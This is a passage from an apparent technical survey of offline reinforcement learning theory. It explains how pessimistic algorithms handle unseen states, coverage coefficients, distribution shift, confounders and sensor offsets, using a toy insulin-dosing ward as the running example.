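At a state where the staff tried only some actions, the untried actions have no recorded rewards to average, so the algorithm needs a rule for them. Jin and colleagues' estimate is 0 when there are no records, and their penalty $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$ then takes its largest value, $\beta$. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, set the reward to 0, treat every next state as equally likely, and subtract a penalty proportional to the number of steps $H$. Under either rule the result is negative, and truncation raises it to 0. A recorded action whose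 estimate exceeds its penalty has a positive score, so the algorithm ranks it above any untried action.

This preference depends on having enough records. With the penalty from the 21-dose example and scores truncated at 0, a dose that averages 0.5 gets a positive score only from its fourteenth trial. Before that, it ties with doses that were never given. Rashidinejad and colleagues do not truncate scores in their bandit algorithm. There, an untried dose has an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores −1, while a dose that earned nothing in its only trial scores −1.83. If every recorded dose had been tried once and earned nothing, the algorithm would choose a dose that nobody had given.

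At a state with no records, there is no data on which to base the penalty. In the two-step ward, every patient arrives with high glucose, and low glucose occurs only at the second reading. Jin and colleagues estimate each step separately, so a patient who arrives with low glucose is in an unseen state at step 1. The table adds this patient, and a third action, to the first step. The penalty for an unrecorded state-action pair is 3.

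| Glucose on arrival | Action | Estimate | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gentle dose | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| High | Bold dose | 1.26 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| High | Stop the drip | 0 | 3 | 0 (truncated from −3) |
| Low | Gentle dose | 0 | 3 | 0 (truncated from −3) |
| Low | Bold dose | 0 | 3 | 0 (truncated from −3) |
| Low | Stop the drip | 0 | 3 | 0 (truncated from −3) |

For the patient who arrives low, all three actions tie for the highest score. The theorem holds whichever one is chosen, so the programmer makes the choice, usually without meaning to. Many software routines return the first maximum they find, so if the actions are listed alphabetically, this patient gets the bold dose.

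A larger penalty would not help, because subtracting the same amount from every action leaves their order unchanged. The fallback in Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for sequences of decisions would not help either. The algorithm starts from the action that the staff took most often in each state, and replaces it only when a pessimistic estimate exceeds the current value. In a state with few records, the policy therefore keeps copying the staff. In an unseen state, every action has a count of zero, so the actions tie again. A neural network would rarely produce an exact tie, but its preference in such a state would come from extrapolation, unless the method explicitly trains behaviour there, as a few do.

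### Inapplicable and vacuous bounds

The theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues concerns an average over starting states. To get a result for a single state $x$, suppose every episode starts there. A comparator that takes one action in each state then has an occupancy of at least $1-\gamma$ for $x$ and the action it takes there. If the data distribution gives $x$ zero probability, the ratio of occupancy to data probability is infinite, so the theorem's assumption of a finite $C^*$ fails and the theorem does not apply.

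The theorem of Jin and colleagues applies to $x$, since it assumes nothing about coverage and holds for all starting states at once, but its bound there is too large to be informative. At an unrecorded pair the estimate is 0, while the true value could be anything up to $H$. A penalty that covers the error in every possible environment must therefore be at least $H$, and the bound, which is twice the sum of the penalties, must be at least $2H$. No policy can lose more than $H$. In the toy ward, the bound for the patient who arrives low is at least 6, and the largest possible loss is 2.

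The actual penalty is much larger than the minimum. $\beta$ is proportional to $dH$, where $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 28 steps, $\beta$ is 280,000, leaving out a constant and a logarithm, while the largest possible loss is 28. The bound is correct, but it would also hold for any other policy, including one designed to do harm.

At an unseen starting state, the first penalty is $\beta$ for every action, so the bound is vacuous whatever the optimal policy does. Someone who has only the dataset can detect this more easily than an infinite $C^*$, because $C^*$ depends on the comparator's occupancy and the data distribution, and the learner knows neither. A hospital could use its records to list the starting states with no data. The bound can also be vacuous at recorded starting states from which the optimal policy later reaches unrecorded states,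 but the hospital could not list those.

Yin and Wang also analyse a version of pessimistic value iteration that assumes nothing about coverage and still separates what more data can fix from what it cannot. They add an artificial state that pays nothing and has no exit, and the analysis treats every pair that the staff never visit as leading there. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of this theory, gives the resulting bound as a statistical term that shrinks with the number of episodes, plus an "off-support gap":

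$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}q_h$$

Here $q_h$ is the probability that the optimal policy has left the recorded pairs at or before step $h$. The number of episodes does not appear in the gap. According to the review, even infinite data might not be enough to learn the optimal policy exactly.

The gap grows gradually as the comparator visits uncovered pairs more often, whereas $C^*$ is infinite if the comparator visits even one, however rarely. If the optimal policy leaves the recorded pairs at the first step in 1 per cent of 28-step episodes and otherwise stays within them, the gap is 0.28. If the episode starts at an unseen state, every term is 1 and the gap is $H$, the largest possible loss.

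### Two environments, one dataset

A better algorithm or a sharper proof could not fix this. Let $x$ be a state that never appears in the data, with two available actions, $a$ and $b$. Let $M_a$ and $M_b$ be environments that differ only at $x$. In $M_a$, taking $a$ at $x$ earns a reward of 1 at each of the $H$ steps, and taking $b$ earns nothing. In $M_b$, the rewards for the two actions are swapped.

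No recorded transition starts at $x$, so every recorded transition has the same probability in $M_a$ as in $M_b$. Any algorithm therefore returns the same policy from the same dataset, whichever environment is the real one. Suppose that this policy takes $a$ at $x$ with probability $p$. Its loss from $x$ is

$$H(1-p)\ \text{in } M_a\qquad\text{and}\qquad Hp\ \text{in } M_b.$$

The two losses add up to $H$, so at least one is $H/2$ or more. This holds whether the staff could never have met $x$ or $x$ is missing by chance, because each dataset that lacks $x$ has the same probability in both environments.

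The worst-case loss grows with the number of actions. With $A$ actions, take $A$ environments, each with a different correct action at $x$. The average loss over these environments is $H(1-1/A)$, so the loss is at least that large in one of them. With ten actions and 28 steps, that is 25.2 out of a possible 28. The vacuous bounds are therefore close to the true worst-case loss.

For a single decision, a policy that picks uniformly at random chooses the best of $A$ actions with probability $1/A$. Its expected loss is therefore at most $1-1/A$, and the argument above shows that no rule has a better worst case. A fixed tie-break, such as always taking the first action in the list, can lose the full 1.

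Similar proofs are common in the theory of imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's actions without access to the rewards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a family of environments in which coin flips decide the expert's action at many rarely visited states, and a second hidden parameter sets the rewards at states outside the demonstrations. The demonstrations contain no information about that parameter. If the learner takes one of the actions at a state the expert never enters with probability $u$, its average loss is $(1-u)/2+u/2$, which is 1/2 for every $u$.

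The learner has the same problem even if it knows the dynamics. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a proof in which the learner knows all the transition probabilities and every action leaves the state unchanged. The learner still cannot infer the expert's action at an unvisited state, and its loss there grows in proportion to $H$. In the argument above, $M_a$ and $M_b$ could therefore differ only in their rewards.

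The argument's weak point is its assumption that both environments are possible. If we knew that $x$ behaves like some recorded state, the data might rule out $M_a$ or $M_b$. But in a theory that lists states and treats each one separately, nothing rules out either environment.

### Why the average guarantee survives

These worst cases are consistent with the theorems of the previous section because a state missing from a large dataset is usually rare. Those theorems guarantee that the loss is small when learning from a finite dataset.

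Suppose a ward has records of 1,000 one-step episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1, and one patient in a thousand arrives in a state B. The probability that none of the 1,000 recorded patients was in state B is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If none was, a tie-break decides the policy's action at B, and a patient in B may lose as much as 1 in reward. This adds at most 0.001 to the average loss over all patients, which is small compared with a guaranteed bound of 0.05.

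If the ward later treats 10,000 people, about ten will arrive in state B, and a fixed policy will give all ten the same arbitrary action.

The general version uses the missing mass, which *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) defines as the probability contributed by the states that a dataset never shows. Suppose that a state has starting probability $\rho(s)$ and the record holds $N$ independent episodes. The state is missing with probability $(1-\rho(s))^N$, so its expected contribution is

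$$\rho(s)\,(1-\rho(s))^N<\frac{1}{eN}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A common state contributes little because the record almost certainly includes it, and a very rare state contributes little because it has so little probability to contribute. The worst case is in between, at a probability of about $1/N$, which is where B sits. With $S$ states, the expected missing mass is therefore below $S/(eN)$.

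This is the origin of the second term in the bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for contextual bandits. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

The term $S/N$ covers both unseen states and unseen actions at recorded states. By the definition of $C^*$, the data distribution gives the best action in state $s$ a probability of at least $\rho(s)/C^*$, so the same calculation bounds the total by $C^*S/(eN)$. If the staff gave patients in B the best action half the time, the chance that the 1,000 records contain no example of it is about 0.61. This includes a 0.37 chance that B itself is missing and a 0.24 chance that the staff treated someone in B but never with the best action.

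The matching lower bound also contains $S/N$, so no algorithm can remove that term. With a single state and a $C^*$ of 2, each record contains the best action with probability at least one half, so the chance that the data miss it falls exponentially as $N$ grows. With two or more states, one of them can have a probability of about $1/N$ for any $N$, so the chance that the data miss that state need not shrink as $N$ grows.

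The average guarantee is useful only when there are few states compared with the number of records. Suppose the ward has 1,000 equally likely states, each as rare as B, and the same 1,000 records. About 37 per cent of new patients will then arrive in an unseen state, and the term $S/N$ is 1, which is the largest possible loss. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses a similar spread of rare starting states to show that an expected loss below $\varepsilon$ can require on the order of $S/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. For 1,000 states and a loss of 0.01, that is 100,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If each full patient record in the insulin data were treated as a separate state, nearly all the probability would fall on unseen states, and the bound would be vacuous even on average.

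Longer episodes increase the loss from missing states. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* assigns a loss of $H$ to each unit of missing mass among starting states, because a wrong first action can spoil every step of the episode. In the known-dynamics proof of *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, where patients would stay in the state they arrive in, the unavoidable loss is therefore of order $SH/N$, where $N$ now counts expert episodes.

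*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) describes a harder case, in which the learner doesn't know the dynamics and every right action leads to a freshly drawn state. The learner may then meet an unvisited state at any step, with a total chance of the order of $SH/N$. A wrong action there leads to a state that gives no reward and that the learner can't leave, so it loses reward of the order of $H$. The loss therefore grows to the order of $SH^2/N$. With 1,000 states, 100,000 episodes and 28 steps, ignoring constants, $SH/N$ is 0.28 and $SH^2/N$ is 7.8.

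### Does pessimism keep the policy away from unseen states?

Even if the theorems guarantee nothing for a patient who is already in an unseen state, pessimism might keep the policy from leading other patients into one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with high probability over the dataset, the learned policy's chance of entering a state outside the data distribution's support at any step of an $H$-step episode is at most $\iota$. The support is the set of state-action pairs with positive probability under that distribution. The bound $\iota$ falls towards zero as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

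The proof uses the fact that a guarantee against a covered comparator depends only on data along that comparator's path. The guarantee therefore holds for every reward function that agrees with the data inside the support, including one that imposes a large penalty $R$ for each step outside it, provided the algorithm allows for values that low. Li and colleagues call an algorithm with this property admissible, and they prove that several methods have it, including the algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues.

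A shortened version of their argument shows how the fine works. Let rewards inside the support lie between 0 and 1, let $p$ be the probability that the learned policy leaves it, and let $E$ be the guaranteed limit on its loss. A comparator that never leaves earns at least 0. The learned policy earns at most $H$ and pays at least $Rp$ in expected fines. Since it can fall short of the comparator by at most $E$,

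$$p\le\frac{H+E}{R}$$

With 28 steps and a fine of 2,800, the chance of leaving is at most 1 per cent plus $E/R$. A larger fine reduces the 1 per cent but not necessarily $E/R$. For ATAC, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues analyse, the proven $E$ is proportional to the range of values the algorithm allows for, which has to grow with $R$. This $E$ also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of records, so halving $E/R$ takes eight times as much data.

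The theorem applies only if some policy can stay inside the support from the starting distribution. If some patients arrive outside the support, no such policy exists. The support is defined by the distribution that generated the data, not by the particular dataset, so state B, which has positive probability, can count as inside the support even when the dataset doesn't contain it.

Enough pessimism to bound the loss may not be enough to keep the policy inside the support. Suppose that a gentle dose leads to a state with a score of 0.3. A bold dose leads nine times in ten to a state with a score of 1, and otherwise to a state from which the record holds no decisions, perhaps because those patients moved to another unit. Leaving aside the penalties on the doses themselves, truncation gives the unrecorded state a score of 0, so the bold dose scores 0.9 and the policy chooses it, sending one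 patient in ten into the unrecorded state. If that state scored −20 instead, the bold dose would score −1.1 and the policy would choose the gentle one. Zero is the lowest possible value, so truncating there is pessimistic enough for the loss bound of Jin and colleagues, but it adds no penalty for leaving the support.

Copying the staff's actions can still lead to a state from which nothing was recorded if the records stop early, for instance because someone intervened. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where the recorded runs ended whenever they touched lava. A program that copied the recorded actions failed. Pessimistic value iteration reached the goal even when the researchers replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives, because it treats a run that ends early as having the lowest return.

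They then repeated this test on simulated robots. One was a one-legged hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls. Trained on medium-quality data, ATAC scored 94.0 with all rewards set to zero and 84.8 with the true rewards, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The policy that collected the data scored 44.3. Rewards of zero contain no information about the task, so the result must come from the data, where staying within the recorded behavior meant staying upright.

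A policy that stays inside the data does not always do well. In the same tests, a running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, and one of its datasets mixes expert runs with mediocre ones. On that dataset, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true rewards and 46.4 with zero rewards. To guarantee good performance under wrong rewards, Li and colleagues must therefore also assume that policies which stay inside the support and do well on the recorded rewards are near-optimal for the true ones.

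Some cautious algorithms are not cautious enough. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 81.4 on medium-quality data from a two-legged walker when trained with the true rewards and 2.0 when all rewards were set to zero. For most of the algorithms, including ATAC and conservative Q-learning, Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward. They ran the trained policies in the simulator and kept the settings that scored best. A hospital would have to choose its degree of pessimism without that test.

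## What happens to a guarantee when starting states or observations change?

The results so far assume that new patients arrive in the same way as the recorded ones. But a ward may begin to admit patients from another unit or buy new glucose meters. Either change can invalidate a guarantee even if the dynamics, meaning how patients' bodies respond to insulin, stay the same.

### Reweighting the loss

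*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) considers one-step problems in which the mix of patients changes but the reward for each action in each kind of patient does not. The best action for each kind of patient therefore stays the same. This is also true over many steps, because in an MDP a single policy is optimal from all states. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the learned policy may now meet the states it handles badly more often.

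Let $\rho$ be the old starting distribution, $\rho'$ the new one, and $\ell(s)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)$ the learned policy's loss from state $s$. The value of a policy from a given state depends only on the rewards and the dynamics, so $\ell(s)$ doesn't change. The new average loss is

$$\sum_s\rho'(s)\,\ell(s)=\sum_s\frac{\rho'(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\rho(s)\,\ell(s)\le\max_s\frac{\rho'(s)}{\rho(s)}\;\sum_s\rho(s)\,\ell(s)$$

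The loss under the new starting states is at most the old loss times the largest ratio of new to old starting probability, by a change of measure.

Take state B from the last section, in which one patient in a thousand arrives, and suppose that half of all patients now arrive in it. The largest ratio of new to old probability is then 500. If the policy loses 1 on every patient in B and nothing on anyone else, its average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.5, which is the most the bound allows. If the hospital knows only that the old loss was at most 0.05, the bound becomes 25, which is vacuous because the loss on any patient is at most 1. Using that limit lowers the bound to about 0.52. In the worst case, the policy loses 1 on every patient in B, which accounts for 0.001 of the old 0.05, and the other 0.049 comes from patients who now count about half as much.

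If a new starting state had zero probability before, as a six-year-old did in the adult records, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is infinite, and the old guarantee gives no limit.

The inequality also requires $\ell(s)$ to be non-negative at every state, because replacing a ratio with a larger one raises positive terms but lowers negative ones. This condition holds when the comparator is optimal, since no policy does better than an optimal one from any state, but it can fail for any other comparator.

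Suppose the learned policy earns 0.01 more than the staff for every patient outside B, and 1 less for patients in B. It beats the staff by 0.009 on average on the old mix but does worse than them by 0.495 on the new one. Its loss relative to the staff was negative on the old mix, so multiplying that loss by a positive number cannot give an upper bound on the new loss. A guarantee that a policy is at least as good as current practice can fail when the patients change, even if the ratio of new to old probabilities is small.

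The best policy in a restricted class can cause the same problem. Suppose the hospital must choose one dose for everybody. The gentle dose earns 0.9 outside B and nothing in B, while the bold dose earns 0.2 outside B and 1 in B. On the old mix the gentle dose is the best policy in the class, so its loss relative to the class is zero. On the new mix the gentle dose earns 0.45 and the bold dose earns 0.6.

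A neural network policy that cannot choose its action separately in each state has to compromise between states. Jiang and Xie point out that such a policy may do well on average over the recorded states while being better than the comparator in some and worse in others. Its average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it does in the states the comparator visits, even if the data cover them. Jiang and Xie list learning with a separate policy class, using a reasonable amount of computation, as an open problem.

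### When new starting states do no harm

The change-of-measure bound uses the old guarantee and does not account for where the data are. The theorem of Jin and colleagues is more informative because it holds for every starting state at once, so we can average its bound over a new starting distribution, even one chosen after training. The averaged bound depends on the penalties along the comparator's path from the new starting states. If the data cover that whole path, the new starting states do not weaken the guarantee.

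This can give a much tighter bound than reweighting. Raising the probability of starting in state B from 0.001 to 0.5 can multiply the concentrability coefficient by 500, but the bound depends on the coefficient's square root, so it grows by a factor of about 22 instead of 500. The reweighted bound has to hold even if all of the old loss was in B. Coverage limits how much of that loss could have been in B, because some of the records are of patients in B.

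The data can cover a starting state even if no recorded episode began there. In the toy ward with the bolder dose, low glucose makes up 0.018 of the records, although no patient arrived with it. Suppose the ward now takes only patients who arrive low, and the comparator brings them back into range by the next reading, as the staff did. The ratio of new to old starting probabilities is infinite for low glucose. But with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the comparator's occupancy from the new start is 0.1 for low glucose and 0.9 for glucose in range. If the staff always took the comparator's action in these two states, the ratios of occupancy to data frequency are $0.1/0.018\approx5.6$ and $0.9/0.882\approx1.02$, so the coefficient is the larger ratio, 5.6.

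Covering the first state alone is not enough, because the comparator could still send these patients on to an unrecorded state.

How much these records improve a guarantee depends on how the theorem measures coverage. The coefficient of 5.6 compares the data with the comparator's occupancy over all steps together. Jiang and Xie note that the analysis of fitted-Q evaluation, which estimates values by a sequence of regressions, requires the data to cover the comparator's states at each step separately. All the new patients are low at the first step, so the ratio there is $1/0.018$, or about 56. The theorem of Jin and colleagues is stricter still because the records are also counted separately by step, so these patients start in a state unseen at that step.

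| What the theorem compares | Coefficient when every patient arrives low |
|---|---|
| Occupancy over all steps, with all records | 5.6 |
| States at each step, with all records | 56 |
| States at each step, with records from that step only | infinite |

The strictest count applies because Jin and colleagues let the dynamics differ from one step to the next, so a patient's response at the second reading may not be evidence about the response at the first. A hospital that assumes the same response at every step can pool its records across steps, but that assumption may be wrong. A patient whose glucose is low because of a dose an hour ago still has insulin in the blood, while one who arrives with low glucose may not. If the recorded state leaves out the remaining insulin, the two patients look identical but respond differently.

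### When the record leaves something out

A missing variable can make a change in patients look like a change in the environment. Suppose that steroids make patients resistant to insulin, but their steroid use isn't recorded. For patients with a certain high reading, the bold dose earns a reward of 0.9 if they take steroids and 0.3 if they don't, while the gentle dose earns 0.5 either way. When 20 per cent of them take steroids, the bold dose earns 0.42 on average, so the gentle dose is better. When 60 per cent do, the bold dose earns 0.66 on average, and a policy that still gives the gentle dose earns 0.16 less than the bold dose would.

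The new patients may have the same distribution of recorded states as the old ones. Every ratio $\rho'(s)/\rho(s)$ is then 1, and the change-of-measure bound wrongly implies that the loss stays the same. The bound requires a state that includes everything relevant to the outcome.

Liao and colleagues show how to repair cases like this with data from several places. Suppose that hospital 1 recorded steroid use and outcomes but has a different share of steroid users, and that hospital 2 has the same share as the new ward but different outcomes. Writing $w$ for steroid use, $x$ for the rest of the record and $Y$ for the reward, the expected reward of action $a$ in the new ward is

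$$\sum_w p^{(2)}(w\mid x)\;\mathbb E^{(1)}[Y\mid x,a,w]$$

where the superscripts say which hospital supplies each part. Neither dataset would be enough alone. Liao and colleagues then choose a policy pessimistically, using confidence sets around the estimates, and prove a bound on its loss in the new ward. To use it, one must know which parts of the problem differ between places, and for each part of the new ward some dataset has to share it. The data must also still cover the patients and actions that matter there.

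### Pessimism only at the start

The penalty in Jin and colleagues' algorithm lowers the estimate at every state and action. The method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) is pessimistic only about the starting state, $s_0$. This gives a better bound from $s_0$ but less protection elsewhere.

The learner has a set $\Pi$ of possible policies and a family $\mathcal F$ of functions that might be the value function $Q$. For each policy $\pi$, it discards the functions that disagree with the data. To measure disagreement, it first computes

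$$\mathcal L(f',f,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ recorded transitions and $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ at $s'$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take. With $f'=f$, this shows how far $f$ is from matching the reward plus its own discounted value at the next state. Part of the mismatch comes from the randomness of the next state and would be there even for the true $Q^\pi$. The learner therefore subtracts the smallest mismatch that any function in the family can achieve:

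$$\mathcal E(f,\pi)=\mathcal L(f,f,\pi)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f',f,\pi)$$

The functions for which $\mathcal E(f,\pi)$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$ form the version space $\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}$. The learner scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at $s_0$, and picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}}f(s_0,\pi)$$

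The proof is short. With a suitable threshold, the version space of every policy contains its true value function with high probability, so each score is at most the policy's true value. The comparator's true value, in turn, is at most the highest value that its version space allows. The learned policy's score is at least as high as the comparator's. The loss against any comparator in $\Pi$ is therefore at most the gap between the highest and lowest values that the comparator's version space allows at $s_0$. If the data cover the comparator's path from $s_0$, that gap is small. Leaving out constants, and assuming that the family is rich enough, the loss is at most

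$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. $C$ is never larger than the usual concentrability coefficient and can be much smaller, because it is the largest factor by which a function's Bellman error, its failure to match its own backup, can be greater on the comparator's path than on the data. A path through unrecorded states can therefore have a finite $C$ if the functions in the family cannot be wrong there without also being wrong on the data.

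Penalties at every state can add up to more caution than the data justify. A function in the version space has to be roughly consistent from one state to the next, so it can't be too low everywhere at once. With linear functions of $d$ features and few actions, Xie and colleagues need fewer samples than Jin and colleagues by a factor of about $d$. Xie and colleagues also show that if the staff's policy is in $\Pi$ and produced the data, the learned policy does at most slightly worse than the staff's policy when both start from $s_0$.

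Away from $s_0$, the estimates can be too high as well as too low. Suppose every patient starts with high glucose, and a gentle dose always brings it into range and keeps it there. Two policies both give the gentle dose, but for a patient with low glucose, one would stop the drip and the other would raise the rate. Starting from $s_0$, glucose never becomes low under either policy, so they have the same true value. If the function family treats each state separately, they also have the same score. The algorithm may then return either one, even if the record contains a thousand patients with low glucose and shows clearly that raising the rate harmed them. Pessimistic value iteration would use those records, because it chooses an action separately in each state.

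A guarantee for a single starting state can also handle a random one, because one can add an artificial first state that leads to a randomly drawn patient. The score is then pessimistic about the average patient, but it may still be too high for some kinds of patient if it is low enough for others. A hospital that expects a new mix of patients should therefore run the algorithm again with that mix. It can reuse the old records, because the theorem doesn't require them to begin where the new patients do, but they must cover the comparator's path from the new mix.

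Searching through all policies is too slow in practice, so Xie and colleagues also give an iterative version called PSPI. In each round it finds a function $f_t$ with a low value at $s_0$ and a small mismatch with the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that $f_t$ rates highly:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta f_t(s,a)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This update applies in every state, whether or not the policy reaches it from $s_0$. Where there are records, $f_t$ has to fit them, so PSPI would probably learn not to raise the rate for patients with low glucose. In an unrecorded state the policy follows whatever values $f_t$ extrapolates to. The proven bound is also weaker. It shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times.

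Versions with neural networks depart further from the theory. Jiang and Xie explain that they usually estimate values backward from the last step and freeze each estimate before fitting the earlier ones, so pessimism about the starting state can hardly influence the estimates for later steps.

### Familiar states, unfamiliar readings

A policy acts on sensor readings, not on the state itself, so a new camera or a badly calibrated sensor can change its input while the state stays the same. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, a 2026 paper on controlling fluid flows, even small shifts in sensor position significantly reduced performance.

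*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of this problem. The learner trains on accurate states, but after deployment it sees $o=s+b$ instead of the true state $s$. The offset $b$ is unknown, stays constant during an episode and may change between episodes. The dynamics and rewards remain the same.

Suppose the learned policy in the toy ward was optimal with the old meter, but a new meter reads one category too high.

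| True glucose | Reading | What the policy does | What it would do with the old meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above anything in the records | Whatever the tie-break or the network gives | Gentle dose |
| In range | High | Gentle dose | Hold the rate |
| Low | In range | Hold the rate | Stop the drip |

Only the first row involves an unseen input. In the other two, the policy gets a familiar reading but takes the wrong action, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not catch the error.

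Which assumption fails depends on what we call the state. If the state is the patient's true glucose, the dynamics and the starting states are unchanged and the data cover all of them. But the theorem bounds the loss of $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$, and the ward is now running $\hat\pi(a\mid s+b)$, which is not the policy the algorithm returned. If the state is the reading, the ward is running the learned policy in a different MDP, because readings now start from a different distribution and a gentle dose at a reading of "high" has different effects. The theorem requires the records and the new patients to come from the same MDP, so it gives no bound for this ward in that case either.

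If the hospital knows the offset, it can subtract it from each reading, and the original guarantee applies in full. If it doesn't, it cannot work out the offset from one reading alone, because infinitely many pairs of state and offset add up to the same number. Knowing how patients usually arrive can help. For example, if every patient arrives with the same known glucose, the hospital can subtract that value from the first reading to get the offset. Ada and colleagues rule out this help by letting episodes start in any state with equal probability.

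The learner then has to use the history. The offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next:

$$o_t-o_{t-1}=(s_t+b)-(s_{t-1}+b)=s_t-s_{t-1}$$

If a robot in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position sensor shows. Ada and colleagues train a model on the offline data to propose states that fit such a sequence of moves, then combine these proposals with a forecast of the sensor's offset based on earlier episodes. They support the method with experiments but do not bound its loss.

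### How much sensor error can a policy tolerate?

Most theory on faulty observations assumes a limit on the size of the fault. In a state-adversarial MDP, an adversary changes what the policy sees but not the true state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) follows most related work in letting each component of the observation change by at most a small $\epsilon$. This assumption fits a slightly noisy meter, but a new camera angle can change most of the pixels by far more than $\epsilon$.

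In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study how much observation probabilities can change before a finished policy becomes unacceptable. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the true state is hidden and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The user sets the largest acceptable drop in value, and the algorithm finds the largest $\delta$ such that the drop stays within that limit even if every observation probability changes by up to $\delta$.

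Suppose a meter has two possible readings and is right 95 per cent of the time, and a policy earns 1 when the reading is right and 0 otherwise. If the hospital accepts a drop of 0.1 in expected reward, then $\delta$ is 0.1, since the meter may be right as little as 85 per cent of the time. In larger problems, the algorithm has to search for the largest acceptable $\delta$. It can do this by repeatedly halving an interval, because a larger $\delta$ only gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case value never improves as $\delta$ grows.

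The answer also depends on whether the fault can vary over time. Kraske and colleagues give the example of a rover deciding whether to cross a patch of sand. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and it measures size before texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it measures the size correctly but its texture sensor wrongly reports "smooth", it drives into the sand. If it gets both wrong, the errors cancel and it takes the safe route. A fixed fault therefore does less damage than one that can depend on what the rover has already observed. The limit for varying faults is never larger than the limit for fixed ones and is much easier to compute, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of the fixed limit.

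This analysis doesn't cover new kinds of observation. An observation with zero probability in the original model must keep zero probability, and the policies that Kraske and colleagues consider need not specify any action for it. For example, $\delta$ does not cover a meter that starts to show an error code it never showed before. Kraske and colleagues also assume a known model of the dynamics and the sensor, which an offline learner doesn't have. The learner could estimate one from the data, but the estimate would be unreliable wherever the data are sparse.

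### Pessimism when the state is hidden

Partial observation also affects the records, because doctors may act on things that nobody writes down, such as a patient's mood. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill but the record doesn't show which, and doctors give the bold dose to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones.

| Dose | Severe | Mild | Average in the record | True average over all patients |
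|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gentle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The bold dose is better for both groups, but it looks worse in the record because it mostly went to sicker patients. Ordinary pessimism doesn't help, because the penalty shrinks as the record grows while the averages stay at about 0.54 and 0.75.

Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, prove a guarantee for this problem. Their algorithm, P3O, uses readings as indirect evidence about the hidden state. For a policy that looks only at the current reading, it uses the reading at the step before and the current one. From these it estimates "bridge functions" $b^\pi_h$, which play the part of value functions but take only recorded quantities as input. The value of a policy is then

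$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a b^\pi_1(a,O_1)\Big]$$

where $O_1$ is the first reading and the average is over the process that produced the data. P3O keeps all the bridge functions that fit the data well enough, scores each policy by the lowest value they allow, and picks the policy with the highest score. The pessimism is again about the value at the start. If the families of functions are rich enough, the loss is at most of the order of $H\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the families and $C^{\pi^*}$ measures coverage of the best policy.

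This coverage condition compares how often the best policy and the staff reach each hidden state with a given history, and also accounts for how likely the staff were to take the action there. Because it does this separately at each step, it has the same weakness as the stricter counts above. If the staff met a hidden state only at step 2, the data from that step do not help a patient who starts in it.

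The readings must also carry enough information about the hidden states. In the simplest case, it is enough that the matrix of probabilities of each reading in each hidden state has rank equal to the number of hidden states, and that the same holds for the previous reading. A meter with two possible readings cannot meet this condition for three hidden states.

Lu and colleagues allow for an imperfect sensor, but it must stay the same throughout. Their POMDP has one starting distribution and one set of observation probabilities, which apply to both the records and the learned policy. If a hospital ward replaces its meters after the records are collected, their algorithm P3O still relies on estimates for the old meters, and their theorem does not limit the policy's loss.

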